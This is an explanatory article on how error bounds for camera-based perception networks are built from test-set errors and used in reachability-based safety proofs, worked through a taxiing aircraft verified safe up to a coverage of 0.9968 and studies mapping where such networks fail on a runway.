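# Error bounds for perception networks from test-set errors, and what a coverage of 0.997 guarantees

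## Perception errors, coverage and worst-case verification

A perception network is a neural network that estimates a few state variables of a machine, such as its position and heading, from sensor data such as camera images. Cars use such networks to keep to their lane, and researchers have built them for drones that land by camera and for aircraft that taxi along a runway centreline. The rest of the machine acts on these estimates. Some are badly wrong, so proving the machine safe requires a limit on how wrong they can be. A common way to get one is to run the network on a test set and choose a limit that contains nearly all of the errors, for example a share of 0.997. That share is the limit's coverage. A mathematical proof then shows that the machine stays safe under every error within the limit.

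A coverage of 0.997 measures something narrower than the share of journeys that end well, though next to the word "safe" it can easily be misread as a promise that 997 journeys in 1,000 will do so.

### From camera to steering wheel

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) describes a car that keeps to its lane by camera. A network called LaneNet picks out the lane in each camera image, which gives an estimate of the car's offset, its sideways distance from the centre of the lane. (Control engineers call this distance the cross-track error, but it is not an error made by the network.) A controller turns the estimated offset into steering, throttle and brake commands. The car moves, and the camera takes the next image from its new position. The car fails if its true offset reaches half the width of the lane.

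Because each image depends on where the last command took the car, errors can build up or cancel out. An estimate half a metre too far to the left makes the controller steer right. The car comes back if the next error points the other way, but it may cross the line if the errors point the same way for two seconds. Such failures are easy enough to find in simulation. Miao and colleagues worked with 45 cruise-control scenarios, across several kinds of weather and road, in which a car that relied on LaneNet and the vehicle detector Yolo broke its safety requirement.

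### True state plus bounded error

Simulation can turn up failures like these, but it cannot show that none remain. That requires a proof, and a proof about the whole loop would have to cover every image the camera might deliver. The main difficulty is the camera and the network, since engineers have verified controllers and laws of motion for decades. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* that a network can have billions of parameters, which puts most realistic ones beyond formal verification. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) note in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* that a camera has no closed-form description, meaning that no formula gives the image from the car's position, the light and the weather. It is also unclear what one would prove about the network,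 because nobody can define a lane marking in terms of pixel colours. It is easy, though, to require that the estimated offset lie within a given number of centimetres of the true one.

Verifiers therefore often avoid modeling images. They replace the camera and the network with the assumption that the estimate equals the true state plus an error, which may take any value within a stated bound. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019) gave an early version in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, treating the network as a noisy sensor and designing the controller to allow for the noise. This approach is attractive because it puts all the uncertainty in one term. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) explain in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* that a verifier who can bound that term does not need to model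 the perception process behind it.

In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) argue that replacing a perception network with the true state plus a bounded error loses no generality, because the bound can always be made large enough to contain every error met in deployment, though a larger bound makes the analysis more pessimistic. This is logically correct, since any wrong estimate is the true state plus some error. But the bound has to be chosen before deployment, from a finite number of tests, and the argument doesn't show how to choose it.

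Another approach is to train a second network to generate the image the camera would take in each state, and to analyse the two networks together. Akinwande and colleagues did this for a car that brakes in an emergency. On a greyscale version of the problem, their verifier settled the whole state space, where an earlier verifier had left 38% undecided. On the colour version, which nobody had verified before, it settled over 80%. The guarantee depends on how accurate the generated images are. An error bound avoids that dependence and works for a network of any size, but it discards all information about which errors occur in which scenes.

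### From a thousand errors to a box

The perception error is the estimate minus the true value, taken separately for each state variable. Measuring it requires test images whose true state is known, which are easy to get in a simulator but expensive to collect on a real road.

Suppose an engineer has 1,000 such images of a lane and computes the error in the offset for each. A histogram, which counts the errors in each interval, typically shows a tall peak near zero and a few errors far from it. To get a bound, the engineer sorts the absolute errors from smallest to largest and reads off the 997th. If it is 0.6 m, then 997 of the 1,000 errors are no larger than 0.6 m in absolute value, and 0.6 m is the bound at a coverage of 0.997. This bound is the 0.997 quantile of the absolute errors, where a quantile is a value that a given share of the data does not exceed.

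The bound of 0.6 m is the 997th smallest of 1,000 test errors, so three errors lie above it. The bound would be the same whether those three were 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 m or 5, 20 and 60 m. The mean absolute error is more sensitive, rising by about 6 cm if the largest error grows from 0.9 to 60 m. An error outside the bound is an exceedance, and the rare large errors at the far end of the distribution are tail errors. The choice of quantile fixes how many test errors are exceedances, but not how large they are.

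Most machines need more than one estimate. If the network also estimates the car's heading, the engineer repeats the procedure for the heading errors and gets a second limit, say 3 degrees. Together, these separate limits are called an element-wise bound. They form a box, which is a rectangle for two variables and has more dimensions for three or more. Lin and colleagues build such boxes at a range of coverages for a taxiing aircraft, the first case discussed below.

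A box that limits offset and heading errors separately can have lower coverage than either limit alone. If three of the 1,000 test images exceed the offset limit and three others exceed the heading limit, each limit has a coverage of 0.997, but the box has a coverage of only 0.994. The corners of the box are also permitted errors, so a proof has to allow for 0.6 m and 3 degrees at the same time, even if no test image showed both.

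### The resemblance to three sigma

The figure 0.997 is familiar from the normal distribution, where a share of 0.9973 lies within three standard deviations of the mean. Weisstein, in *68-95-99.7 Rule*, notes that this rule is specific to the normal distribution. For an arbitrary distribution with finite variance, the share can be as low as about 0.89.

The engineer took the bound from the 997th error in the sorted list, without using a standard deviation or assuming that the errors were normally distributed. The method's strength is that it works for any shape of distribution, but the bound doesn't show how large the remaining errors can be. If the offset errors were normal with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, then 0.6 m would be the three-sigma point, and an error beyond 1.2 m would occur about twice in a billion images. A 997th error of 0.6 m doesn't justify that conclusion on its own,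 because all three larger errors could exceed 1.2 m.

There is good reason not to expect perception errors to follow a normal distribution. Dean and colleagues took it as clear that they would not, and chose worst-case bounds for that reason. In *Semantic and Feature Guided Uncertainty Quantification of Visual Localization for Autonomous Vehicles*, Wu and Campbell (2025) measured the errors of a system that locates a car by matching its camera image against a library of images with known positions. The car drove a real 15 km route in sun, in snow and at night. In poor weather and light, the errors did not follow a normal distribution, and a mixture of several normal distributions of different widths described them better.

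### Four kinds of coverage

The 1,000 toy errors can also show how much room there is in the word "coverage".

Empirical coverage is the share of errors in a given test set that lie inside the bound. Here it is 997 out of 1,000 because the engineer chose the bound to contain that many.

True coverage is the probability that a new error, drawn in the same way as the test errors, lies inside the bound. Nobody can observe it directly, and a second batch of 1,000 images from the same roads might contain one error outside the bound or six. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats the share of misses on a dataset as a noisy estimate of the true share, and notes that a bound with exactly the target coverage on the data does not quite guarantee that coverage for new data. Conformal prediction, which chooses a bound from ranked past errors, corrects for this by going slightly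 further up the ranking, here to the 998th error. If all the test images show dry roads, the true coverage applies only to dry roads, because it is defined for new errors drawn in the same way as the test errors.

Conditional coverage is the probability that an error lies inside the bound given a particular state or environment. Suppose that 40 of the 1,000 images were taken at dusk and that all three exceedances are among them. The bound then holds for 37 of the 40 errors at dusk, a share of 0.925, and for every error in daylight, so the overall figure of 0.997 overstates the coverage for a commuter who drives home at dusk. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses the word "marginal" for coverage that holds only on average over such conditions.

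Per-run coverage is the probability that every error during a whole run lies inside the bound. An empirical per-image coverage of 0.997 is compatible with quite different shares of runs without exceedances. Suppose the 1,000 images come from five drives of 200 images each. If all three exceedances occurred in one drive, four of the five drives had none, but if they occurred in three different drives, only two had none. Five drives are far too few to estimate per-run coverage. Errors in successive images tend to depend on one another, so there is no simple rule for calculating per-run coverage from per-image coverage.

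### Playing against the worst error

Once the error box is defined, the proof usually uses reachability analysis, which computes every state a system can reach, or every state from which it can fail, under all errors inside the box. This can be pictured as a game against an opponent who knows the controller and chooses the most harmful error in the box at every instant. If this opponent cannot force a failure, no sequence of errors inside the box can cause one.

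In the car example, the offset error is bounded by 0.6 m and the lane edges are 1.8 m to either side of the centre. For simplicity, we ignore the car's heading and assume the controller steers left whenever the estimated offset is to the right, and right whenever it is to the left. When the car is 0.5 m right of centre, the opponent can shift the estimate by 0.6 m, so the controller receives "0.1 m left" and steers further right. Beyond 0.6 m, even the largest permitted error leaves the estimate on the right, so the controller steers back well short of the edge and is provably safe. With a bound of 2 m, the same controller is unsafe, because the opponent could make it steer the car out of the lane.

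Real systems have headings, speeds and awkward geometry, so the analysis needs a computer, which can work forward or backward. Forward analysis starts from the initial states, computes a set that encloses everywhere the system could be one step later, repeats this up to a time limit, and checks that none of the sets contains a failure state. Backward analysis starts from the failure states and collects the states that can lead to them. These form the backward reachable tube, the set of starting states from which the system can enter a failure state within a time limit. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) distinguishes the tube from the backward reachable set, which contains only the states that lead to failure at exactly the final moment. Verification needs the tube because a car that crosses the lane edge after five seconds has failed even if it is back in the lane after twenty.

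Lin and colleagues compute the tube by assigning each state its smallest margin to failure over the whole run when the opponent plays optimally. States with a margin of zero or less belong to the tube. A larger box gives the opponent more choices, so it cannot make the tube smaller.

For a starting state outside the tube, the analysis shows that the system is safe if every error stays inside the bound. It doesn't give the probability that the errors will do so. The computation takes the error bound of 0.6 m and 3 degrees as given, and the result would be the same if the engineer had guessed those numbers. Mitra and colleagues divide the argument into correctness, which is safety under the assumed limits on perception error, and conformance, which is the claim that the real network's errors stay within those limits. Reachability analysis settles correctness, but the only evidence for conformance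 is test data.

With such a theorem, the per-run coverage is a lower bound on the probability of safety, because the theorem applies to every run without an exceedance, provided the model of the car's motion is right. The actual probability may be much higher. One image with a 2 m error hardly moves a car, and a real network may never hold its error at a corner of the box for twenty seconds, as the opponent often does. But if tail errors come in streaks, most runs that contain one could end badly, and the theorem does not distinguish between these two situations.

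A probability of safety may apply to each instant or to a whole trajectory. Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, include the uncertainty of the estimate in the reachability computation and obtain safety with a prescribed probability at each instant. They note that the same probability for the whole trajectory would be a stronger result, which they do not establish. The two probabilities can differ widely. Suppose 100 cars each drive for twenty seconds, and exactly one car is over the lane edge in each second, a different one each time. At any given second 99 of the 100 cars are in their lane, but 20 of the drives include a lane departure.

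## A taxiing aircraft verified up to a coverage of 0.9968

In the first case, an aircraft uses a camera to steer itself along a runway. Lin and colleagues used its perception network's errors on a set of test images to construct boxes that bound the error with increasing coverage. For each box, they computed whether the worst errors inside it could push the aircraft off the runway within 20 seconds. When the aircraft started on the centreline, it was safe up to a coverage of 0.9968 and unsafe at 0.997. The study dates from November 2025 and appeared at the Learning for Dynamics and Control conference in June 2026.

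The two coverages differ by two test images in every 10,000. Following the calculation from the steering law onward helps show how such a small difference can reverse a safety verdict.

### The aircraft and its steering law

The problem comes from *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021). A Cessna 208B Grand Caravan with a camera on its right wing taxis down a runway at 5 m/s in the flight simulator X-Plane. A network estimates the aircraft's offset p (its sideways distance from the centreline in metres) and heading θ (the angle between its direction of travel and the centreline) from each image. Both are positive to the right.

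Lin and colleagues describe the motion with three equations, in which v is the speed of 5 m/s and u is the rate of turn:

rate of change of p = v sin θ

rate of change of the distance along the runway = v cos θ

rate of change of θ = u

The controller sets the rate of turn from the two estimates. If e_p is the error in the offset and e_θ the error in the heading, then

u = tan(a (p + e_p) + b (θ + e_θ)).

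The gains a and b set how strongly the controller reacts to each estimate. Lin and colleagues use a = −0.013 and b = −0.44, with angles in radians. Both are negative because an aircraft that is right of the centreline, or pointing right, should turn left. If the aircraft is 5 m right of the centreline and pointing straight ahead, and the estimates have no error, it turns left at about 0.065 radians (3.7 degrees) per second.

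They took the gains from *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022), where the first gain is −0.74. The two values agree because 0.74 is in degrees per metre, and 0.74 degrees is 0.013 radians. The tangent comes from the steering of a wheeled vehicle. In the model of Katz and colleagues, the controller sets the angle of the steered wheels, and the aircraft turns at v/L times the tangent of that angle, where L is the distance between the front and back wheels. L is 5 m and v is 5 m/s, so v/L is 1 and drops out of the formula.

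The aircraft fails if it gets 10 m or more from the centreline. It starts on the centreline, 100 m down the runway, pointing straight ahead. The analysis covers 20 seconds, in which the aircraft travels about 100 m.

### From histograms to limits

To find out how large e_p and e_θ can be, Lin and colleagues ran the network on X-Plane images of the runway and plotted a histogram of the errors in each variable. For each coverage c between 0 and 1, they then computed a limit E_p on the absolute offset error and a limit E_θ on the absolute heading error, which they call element-wise norm bounds. They plot these limits as two curves that rise with c, and each value of c gives one box for the reachability analysis.

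They do not give the size of the test set, but they cite the *NASA ULI Aircraft Taxi Dataset* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021), a public collection of simulated wing-camera images labelled with the aircraft's true position and heading. *Synthesizing Adversarial Visual Scenarios for Model-Based Robotic Control* (2022) uses the same collection and reports 11,000 test images for each of four conditions: morning, afternoon, overcast and night. If one of those sets supplied the errors, a coverage of 0.9968 puts a limit at the 10,965th smallest error and a coverage of 0.997 puts it at the 10,967th. The verification result would then depend on a difference of two places in the sorted list of errors, and the coverage of a fixed box could easily change by more than that on a fresh set of 11,000 images.

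It is also unclear whether c applies to each variable separately or to both jointly. In the first case, E_p contains a share c of the offset errors and E_θ a share c of the heading errors. In the second, a share c of the images have both errors inside the box. The phrase "element-wise" and the separate histograms suggest the first reading but do not confirm it.

Under the first reading, the joint coverage at c = 0.997 can be anywhere from 0.994 to 0.997, depending on how many images have both errors over their limits. At c = 0.9968, the range is 0.9936 to 0.9968, so between 35 and 70 images in a test set of 11,000 would have an error outside the verified box. The number is probably closer to 35 if the network tends to get both estimates wrong when it fails to detect the centreline.

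Under the second reading, many boxes have the same joint coverage, because an engineer can tighten the limit on the offset and loosen the one on the heading without changing the number of images inside. "A coverage of 0.997" therefore does not identify a single box unless the method includes a rule for choosing among them, and the controller may be safe under one box and unsafe under another.

### The worst error at each instant

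The reachability analysis gives each state a value V, its smallest margin to failure against the opponent. A natural margin here is 10 − |p|, the distance left before the aircraft is 10 m from the centreline. At the end of the 20 seconds, V is the current margin. The program then works backwards in time, and each step requires the Hamiltonian, which is how fast the opponent can make V fall.

V changes because the state moves. Write β1, β2 and β3 for the slopes of V with respect to the offset, the distance along the runway and the heading. The rate of change of V along the motion is each slope times the rate of change of its variable:

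β1 v sin θ + β2 v cos θ + β3 tan(a (p + e_p) + b (θ + e_θ))

The Hamiltonian is the smallest value of this expression over all errors in the box. The errors appear only in the last term, so the opponent minimizes β3 times the tangent. The tangent increases as long as its argument stays between −π/2 and π/2 (about 1.57). With the original gains, the argument stays in this range. Even at the corner of the grid, 11 m and 28 degrees off, it is only 0.36 without errors, and perception errors would have to add another 1.2 to leave the range.

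If β3 is positive, the opponent therefore wants the argument as small as possible, and if β3 is negative, as large as possible. The offset error contributes a × e_p to the argument and the heading error contributes b × e_θ. Each contribution is a straight-line function of its error, so its smallest and largest values lie at the limits. The best choice for the opponent is

e_p = −sign(β3 a) E_p and e_θ = −sign(β3 b) E_θ,

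where the sign function is 1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. If β3 is zero, the error makes no difference at that instant.

The published formulas contain "sin" where the derivation gives the sign function. This is almost certainly a misprint for "sgn", since a sine would not produce the worst case. For example, if V changes by 8 m per radian of heading (β3 = 8), the sine formulas set the offset error to about a tenth of its limit and give the heading error the wrong sign, so the heading error helps the aircraft. A program that used the sine would compute tubes that are too small and classify unsafe states as safe.

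In the correct formulas, a and b have the same sign, so the opponent always gives e_p and e_θ the same sign. Only two of the box's four corners can therefore be the worst, the one where the network estimates both the aircraft's position and its heading as too far right, and the one where it estimates both as too far left. At the other two corners, the errors partly cancel.

The size of the box therefore affects the original controller only through the sum 0.013 E_p + 0.44 E_θ. Dividing by 0.013 gives a length in metres, E_p + 33.8 E_θ, which I will call the reach of the box. Boxes with equal reach get the same verification result, even if their shapes differ.

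An engineer could avoid the question of joint coverage by computing e_p + 33.8 e_θ for each test image and sorting the absolute values, which gives a single limit with a single coverage. For the same share of images, this limit can never exceed the reach of the box, and it does not combine a large offset error from one image with a large heading error from another. But the factor of 33.8 depends on the controller's gains, so each new controller needs its own ranking.

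### How far a constant error moves the aircraft

Lin and colleagues computed V for a series of coverages, each taking at most two seconds on one graphics processor. The tube grows as coverage increases, and it reaches the starting state somewhere between 0.9968 and 0.997.

The following calculation is an illustration that does not appear in the study. Suppose both errors stay constant. The aircraft comes to rest, in the sense that it stops moving sideways and taxis parallel to the centreline, when its true heading is zero and the controller asks for no turn. That requires a (p + e_p) + b e_θ = 0, which gives

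p = −(e_p + (b/a) e_θ) = −(e_p + 33.8 e_θ).

A constant offset error of 1 m moves the aircraft's resting position by 1 m, because the aircraft steers to where the estimated offset is zero. A constant heading error of 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees) moves it by 3.4 m. If the network estimates the heading too far right, the controller steers left, and the aircraft drifts left until the offset term cancels the effect of the heading error. The drift is large because the gain on the offset is small.

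A linear approximation, which replaces sin θ by θ and the tangent by its argument, is accurate enough for the aircraft's path to that position. On the way to a resting position 10 m out, the heading never exceeds about 12 degrees, where θ and sin θ differ by less than 1%. Under this approximation, the offset behaves like a weight on a damped spring, and the aircraft covers 90% of the distance in about 13 seconds and 99.9% in 20.

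With these gains, an error that changes over time does no more harm than a constant one, at least within 20 seconds. In the linear approximation, a push to the left at any moment moves the final position left, so the opponent does best by pushing left the whole time, with both errors at their limits. The aircraft then gets at most 99.9% of the way to the reach. Given unlimited time, the opponent could gain about 1% by reversing the error at the right moment.

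The starting state therefore becomes unsafe when the reach of the box passes 10 m. With an offset limit of 3 m and a heading limit of 0.20 radians, the reach is 3 + 33.8 × 0.20, or about 9.8 m, and the aircraft stays within its limits by about 20 cm. If the heading limit is raised to 0.21 radians, about half a degree more, the reach is 10.1 m. The aircraft then crosses the 10 m line and the verdict changes to "unsafe", although the worst path has moved outwards by only about 30 cm.

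The same reasoning applies to the real test errors. If the linear approximation holds, the reach of Lin and colleagues' box must pass 10 m at a coverage close to 0.9968. At that coverage, the heading limit would be about 0.24 radians (14 degrees) if the offset limit were 2 m, and about 0.15 radians (8 degrees) if it were 5 m. In either case, the test set contains a few dozen very bad estimates for every 10,000 images, and these determine whether the verification succeeds.

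How much the box grows between the two coverages depends on how the tail errors are spaced. If the errors followed a normal distribution, going from 0.9968 to 0.997 would enlarge each limit by only 0.7%, and a reach of 10 m would grow by 7 cm. In a sparse tail, the next error in the ranking may be much larger. But even a tiny increase can change the verdict from safe to unsafe. The boxes grow with coverage, so if the controller is safe for small boxes and unsafe for large ones, the verdict must change at some box size, and the box at 0.9968 may be just below it.

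### Controllers with other gains

A different choice of gains can make the aircraft safe at a coverage of 0.997. Lin and colleagues held the box fixed at that coverage and computed the value of the starting state for many combinations of a and b. The value was below zero for the original controller but above zero for a region of other combinations. They simulated one controller from this safe region against the worst errors in the box, and the aircraft stayed on the runway. They propose using the method to try many controllers and keep the one with the largest margin.

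They also looked at two controllers from the unsafe region, which fail in different ways. One has a high gain on the offset, so when the network misjudges the aircraft's sideways position, the controller corrects too hard and sends the aircraft past the opposite limit. The other has a high gain on the heading. It keeps the estimated heading close to zero, so the aircraft seems aligned with the centreline while it drifts off course.

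The linear approximation shows both effects. The table assumes the same centreline start and unsafe box as the example above, with limits of 3 m and 0.21 radians. The gains in the last three rows are illustrative and differ from those in the study.

| Gain on offset (a) | Gain on heading (b) | Resting distance under a constant error | Furthest distance in 20 s under the worst errors |
|---|---|---|---|
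| −0.013 | −0.44 | 10.1 m | 10.1 m |
| −0.026 | −0.44 | 6.6 m | 7.8 m |
| −0.13 | −0.44 | 3.7 m | 8.8 m |
| −0.013 | −0.88 | 17.2 m | 13.5 m |

Doubling the gain on the offset makes the aircraft safe with more than 2 m to spare, although the network and its errors are the same. The controller now gives the offset more weight relative to the heading, so a heading error of 0.1 radians shifts the aircraft sideways by 1.7 m instead of 3.4 m.

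With ten times the original gain, a constant error does even less harm, but the aircraft now swings from side to side. The opponent can reverse the error at each swing and drive the aircraft to more than twice its resting distance. The linear figure of 8.8 m is probably not reliable here, because the tangent in the formula is no longer close to linear. At an estimated offset of 12 m, the tangent's argument is 1.56, just short of π/2. In the original steering model, the nose wheel would then be almost sideways, and the formula gives a turn rate of more than 90 radians per second, which no aircraft can achieve.

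Doubling the gain on the heading fails for the opposite reason. In the extreme case, the controller would hold the estimated heading at zero and ignore the offset. The true heading would then be off by the full 0.21 radians. At 5 m/s, the aircraft would drift sideways at about 1 m/s and leave the runway in less than ten seconds.

The search for better gains assumes that the box covers the network's errors as often under new gains as under the original ones. Lin and colleagues use the same box, taken from a fixed set of test images, for every controller. But a controller with different gains takes the aircraft to different offsets and headings, where the camera has a different view. If the network makes larger errors there, they may fall outside the box more often than they did with the original controller, even though the new one appears safe at 0.997.

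### The accuracy of the grid

Lin and colleagues describe the taxiing verification as exact, which is true of the Hamiltonian because they have a formula for it. When a controller is too complicated for a formula, they have to bound its output, which makes the tube larger than it should be. Tools that track the reachable states with boxes or similar shapes overestimate in this way at every step. In a separate test with a simulated rover, the verification tool NNV 2.0 produced tubes 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as those of Lin and colleagues, and the ratio rose as the time horizon grew from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. Such a tool may therefore give an "unsafe" verdict for a safe system. For the taxiing aircraft, the formula rules out this source of overestimation.

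The values of V come from a numerical solution on a grid with 101 points in each of three dimensions. The grid covers offsets from −11 to 11 m, distances from 100 to 250 m along the runway, and headings from −0.49 to 0.49 radians. Neighbouring points are 0.22 m apart across the runway, 1.5 m along it and about 0.01 radians in heading. Chakraborty and Bansal, who used a grid of the same size for the same aircraft, call their result a numerical approximation.

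A solver can locate the edge of the tube more precisely than the grid spacing because it interpolates between the points. But in the example above, changing the heading limit by 0.01 radians reversed the verdict, and with normally distributed errors, raising the coverage from 0.9968 to 0.997 would move the worst path by 7 cm, a third of a grid cell. At that scale, the numerical error could be as large as the margin, so the fourth decimal of 0.9968 is somewhat uncertain until someone repeats the calculation on a finer grid. Halving the spacing in every direction gives about eight times as many points and roughly twice as many time steps, so a two-second calculation would take about half a minute.

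### What "safe" and "unsafe" mean here

The verdict at 0.9968 holds only while every error stays inside the box, and the per-run coverage of that box may be much lower than 0.9968. It also holds only if the aircraft moves according to the three equations, which leave out wind, skidding tyres and changes of speed.

At a coverage of 0.997, at least one sequence of permitted errors takes the aircraft off the runway. Near the threshold, this requires both errors to stay at or near their limits, with the same sign, for almost the whole 20 seconds, or about 100 m of runway. The analysis does not determine whether the network would ever produce such errors.

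How likely the worst case is depends mostly on whether errors persist from one image to the next. If the network delivers ten estimates per second, with independent errors spread evenly over the unsafe box from the example, the errors largely cancel. In the linear approximation, the offset then has a standard deviation of only 0.4 m, whereas a persistent opponent can push the aircraft 10.1 m with errors from the same box. If something on the runway misleads the network for as long as it is in view, the errors do not cancel, and the opponent's strategy becomes more plausible.

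Lin and colleagues found the same gap in their second case study, a rover that steers around obstacles in the dark. For every state on the grid, they simulated 10,000 runs with errors drawn at random from the permitted range and recorded the worst outcome. The random runs missed many of the states that the reachability analysis had found unsafe. Lin and colleagues treat this as an argument for reachability analysis, since random testing would have classed as safe some states from which the rover can crash. The result is equally good evidence that the rover can start from an "unsafe" state in thousands of random runs without crashing.

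Taxiing networks also perform far better in tests under ordinary conditions than a worst-case verdict suggests. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) reports 400 simulated runs of an earlier network under four kinds of cloud, with the aircraft starting up to 5 m from the centreline and up to 20 degrees off course. After 20 seconds, no aircraft was much more than 1 m from the centreline. The paper warns that success in these conditions does not carry over to a surface with skid marks, puddles and paint spots. Katz and colleagues proved that, under the steering law with the original gains, the aircraft stays on the runway for every runway image that a second network, the generator, can produce. Their result is compatible with an "unsafe" verdict at 0.997, because the generator ties each image to a particular state, whereas a box lets the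 opponent use the largest errors in any state.

The coverage measures how hard the test was, so the aircraft can pass at 0.9968 and fail at the harder 0.997. Neither verdict gives a probability of 0.997 or 0.003. The threshold is a reasonable score for comparing two controllers that rely on the same network and test images, but a poor one for comparing two networks, because the network with the higher threshold could still make more of its errors in long streaks.

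The box is also the same along the whole runway. The opponent may use a heading error of 0.21 radians at any point, even if the network made errors of that size only beside one painted marking. The steering law and the 10 m line do not depend on the distance along the runway either, so in principle the grid's 101 slices along the runway all contain the same answer.

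## Taxiing errors concentrated at particular places on the runway

The view from the wing camera changes as the aircraft moves along the runway, so a taxiing network's errors can cluster at particular places. A histogram of the errors does not show where they occurred. In 2022, Chakraborty and Bansal mapped where a taxiing network makes errors and which of those errors take the aircraft off the runway. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) extended the mapping to five runways and several lighting conditions.

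Both studies use the same simulated aircraft and flight simulator as the 2025 verification, and Bansal is an author of all three. All three may also use the same network, but the papers don't include enough detail to confirm this. The two failure studies cite Katz and colleagues for the details of their network, while Lin and colleagues do not identify theirs or describe how their test images were spread along the runway. The errors that determined the verification result at 0.997 may therefore not include any from the trouble spots described below. Those spots are still good evidence of how a taxiing network's errors can be distributed.

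### A map built from a million images

Chakraborty and Bansal used the errors that the network actually makes, whereas Lin and colleagues let an opponent choose them, so Chakraborty and Bansal needed an image for every state. Their grid has just over a million states, the same size as the one in the 2025 verification. For each state, the simulator rendered the image that the wing camera would take there, and the network's estimates from that image determined the rate of turn. A solver then worked backwards from the runway edges to compute the backward reachable tube, which here contains the states from which the aircraft leaves the runway with this network, on this runway, at this time of day.

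Some of those states would lead to failure with any network, because an aircraft close to the edge and pointing outwards has no room to turn. To identify them, Chakraborty and Bansal computed a second tube assuming perfect estimates. It lay entirely inside the first, and failures from states in the first tube but outside the second are due to the network's errors.

The whole calculation took about 6.5 hours, most of it spent on rendering images and running the network. Simulating a separate run from every grid point would have taken about 67 days by their estimate, because each run needs a new image at every step. The solver uses each grid image once and works out from it where every path that passes nearby leads, so the tube is approximate between grid points.

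### A side strip taken for the centreline

The network was least accurate near the edges of the runway. When the aircraft was close to an edge and pointing away from the centreline, the camera captured only a small part of the runway and the estimates had large errors. The map of large errors closely resembled the map of states that lead to failure.

The tube was also larger on the right of the centreline with the real network, whereas it was symmetrical with perfect estimates. Chakraborty and Bansal traced this to the camera, which sits on the right wing and so has a wider view of the runway when the aircraft is left of the centreline.

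A more surprising failure appeared 110 m along the runway, where the morning tube was unusually large on the right-hand side. Chakraborty and Bansal simulated a run from one of the extra states and examined the images from it. The network had mistaken a painted side strip for the centreline, and the aircraft followed the strip off the runway.

To test this explanation, they covered the strip in the morning images with a patch of the runway's own colour and repeated the run. The aircraft completed its task, as it also did at night without the patch, because the strip was then too dark for the network to detect. They then took the night image at the starting state and blended in the morning version of the strip at different strengths. The error in the estimated offset shrank as the strip got dimmer. Because the patch and the blending changed only the strip, they are much stronger evidence than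 a resemblance between two maps, although the published results cover a single starting state.

Darkness helped at that spot but did harm elsewhere. At 190 m, an aircraft starting near the left edge taxied safely in the morning but left the runway at night, when the network could no longer detect the centreline. Chakraborty and colleagues found the same two effects in 2024. They also found that cloud made little difference, and they attribute this to a step that averages neighbouring pixels before the network receives the image. An evening shadow of the aircraft on the runway also did little harm. Without such a map, a list of risky conditions might well have included the shadow and omitted the paint.

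With random testing, Chakraborty and Bansal needed 145 simulated runs on average to find the side-strip failure once. If each run has an independent 1 in 145 chance of finding it, 100 runs will miss it about half the time, and an engineer needs about 430 runs to have a 95% chance of finding it.

### Coverage on average and coverage at one spot

An error box can have a coverage of 0.997 and still miss every error at a similar spot. Suppose the test images are spread evenly over the range of the grid, which is 22 m of offset, 150 m of runway and 56 degrees of heading. A region 4.4 m wide and 11.25 m long that spans 11.2 degrees of heading makes up a fifth of the offsets, 7.5% of the length and a fifth of the headings, or 0.3% of the whole range. About 30 of 10,000 test images would come from this region. If the error box contains every error from outside the region and none from inside it,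 the average coverage is 0.997 even though the coverage in the region is zero.

An aircraft that taxis through the region at 5 m/s spends 2.25 seconds there, so at ten estimates per second it is certain to get about 22 exceedances in a row. If exceedances were independent, each with a probability of 0.003, the chance of 22 in succession would be less than 1 in 10^55.

In the simulator, each state has exactly one image for a given runway, hour and kind of weather, and the network always gives the same output for the same image. The error at each state is therefore a fixed number, either inside the box or outside it, so the conditional coverage at any single state is either one or zero. An average coverage of 0.997 means that coverage is one over 99.7% of the tested range.

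What "how much" means depends on the test set. If a share w₁ of the test images comes from one part of the runway, where the conditional coverage is c₁, a share w₂ from another part, where it is c₂, and so on, then

average coverage = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …

The histogram of errors has the same weights. Each place counts in proportion to its number of test images, regardless of how often aircraft go there or what happens to them there. Suppose a box misses 3% of the errors near the runway edges and none elsewhere. If a tenth of the test images show the edges, the average coverage is 0.997. If half of them do, it is 0.985, and if a hundredth do, it is 0.9997, even though the network and the box are the same.

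This matters because the images researchers collect often don't reflect normal taxiing. Katz and colleagues trained their image generator on 10,000 states drawn uniformly, with offsets from −11 to 11 m and headings from −30 to 30 degrees. Only about 9% of such states are within 1 m of the centreline, where a working controller keeps the aircraft most of the time. If Lin and colleagues' test images were spread in the same way, many of the tail errors probably came from near the edges, and an aircraft that stays near the centreline would encounter errors above the bound less often than the average suggests. An aircraft whose route passes a misleading strip could encounter them far more often. Nobody can tell from the coverage figure which case applies.

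### Large errors that do no harm

The danger of an error also depends on its direction, the aircraft's position and how long the error lasts, but the examples so far count every exceedance as equally bad. In the taxiing case, the worst combination of errors in the unsafe box has the same effect as misjudging the offset by 10.1 m. Suppose that error lasts for the 2.25 seconds it takes to cross the region above. Under the linear approximation from that case, an aircraft that enters the region on the centreline, parallel to it, swings out by about 2.3 m and then returns.

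If the aircraft enters 9 m to the right of the centreline, pointing 8.6 degrees further right, it would turn back at about 9.3 m with correct estimates. With the same error acting to the right, it leaves the runway after 1.8 seconds. If the error acts to the left, the controller turns the aircraft back sooner than it would with correct estimates. All three errors have the same size and count equally towards coverage.

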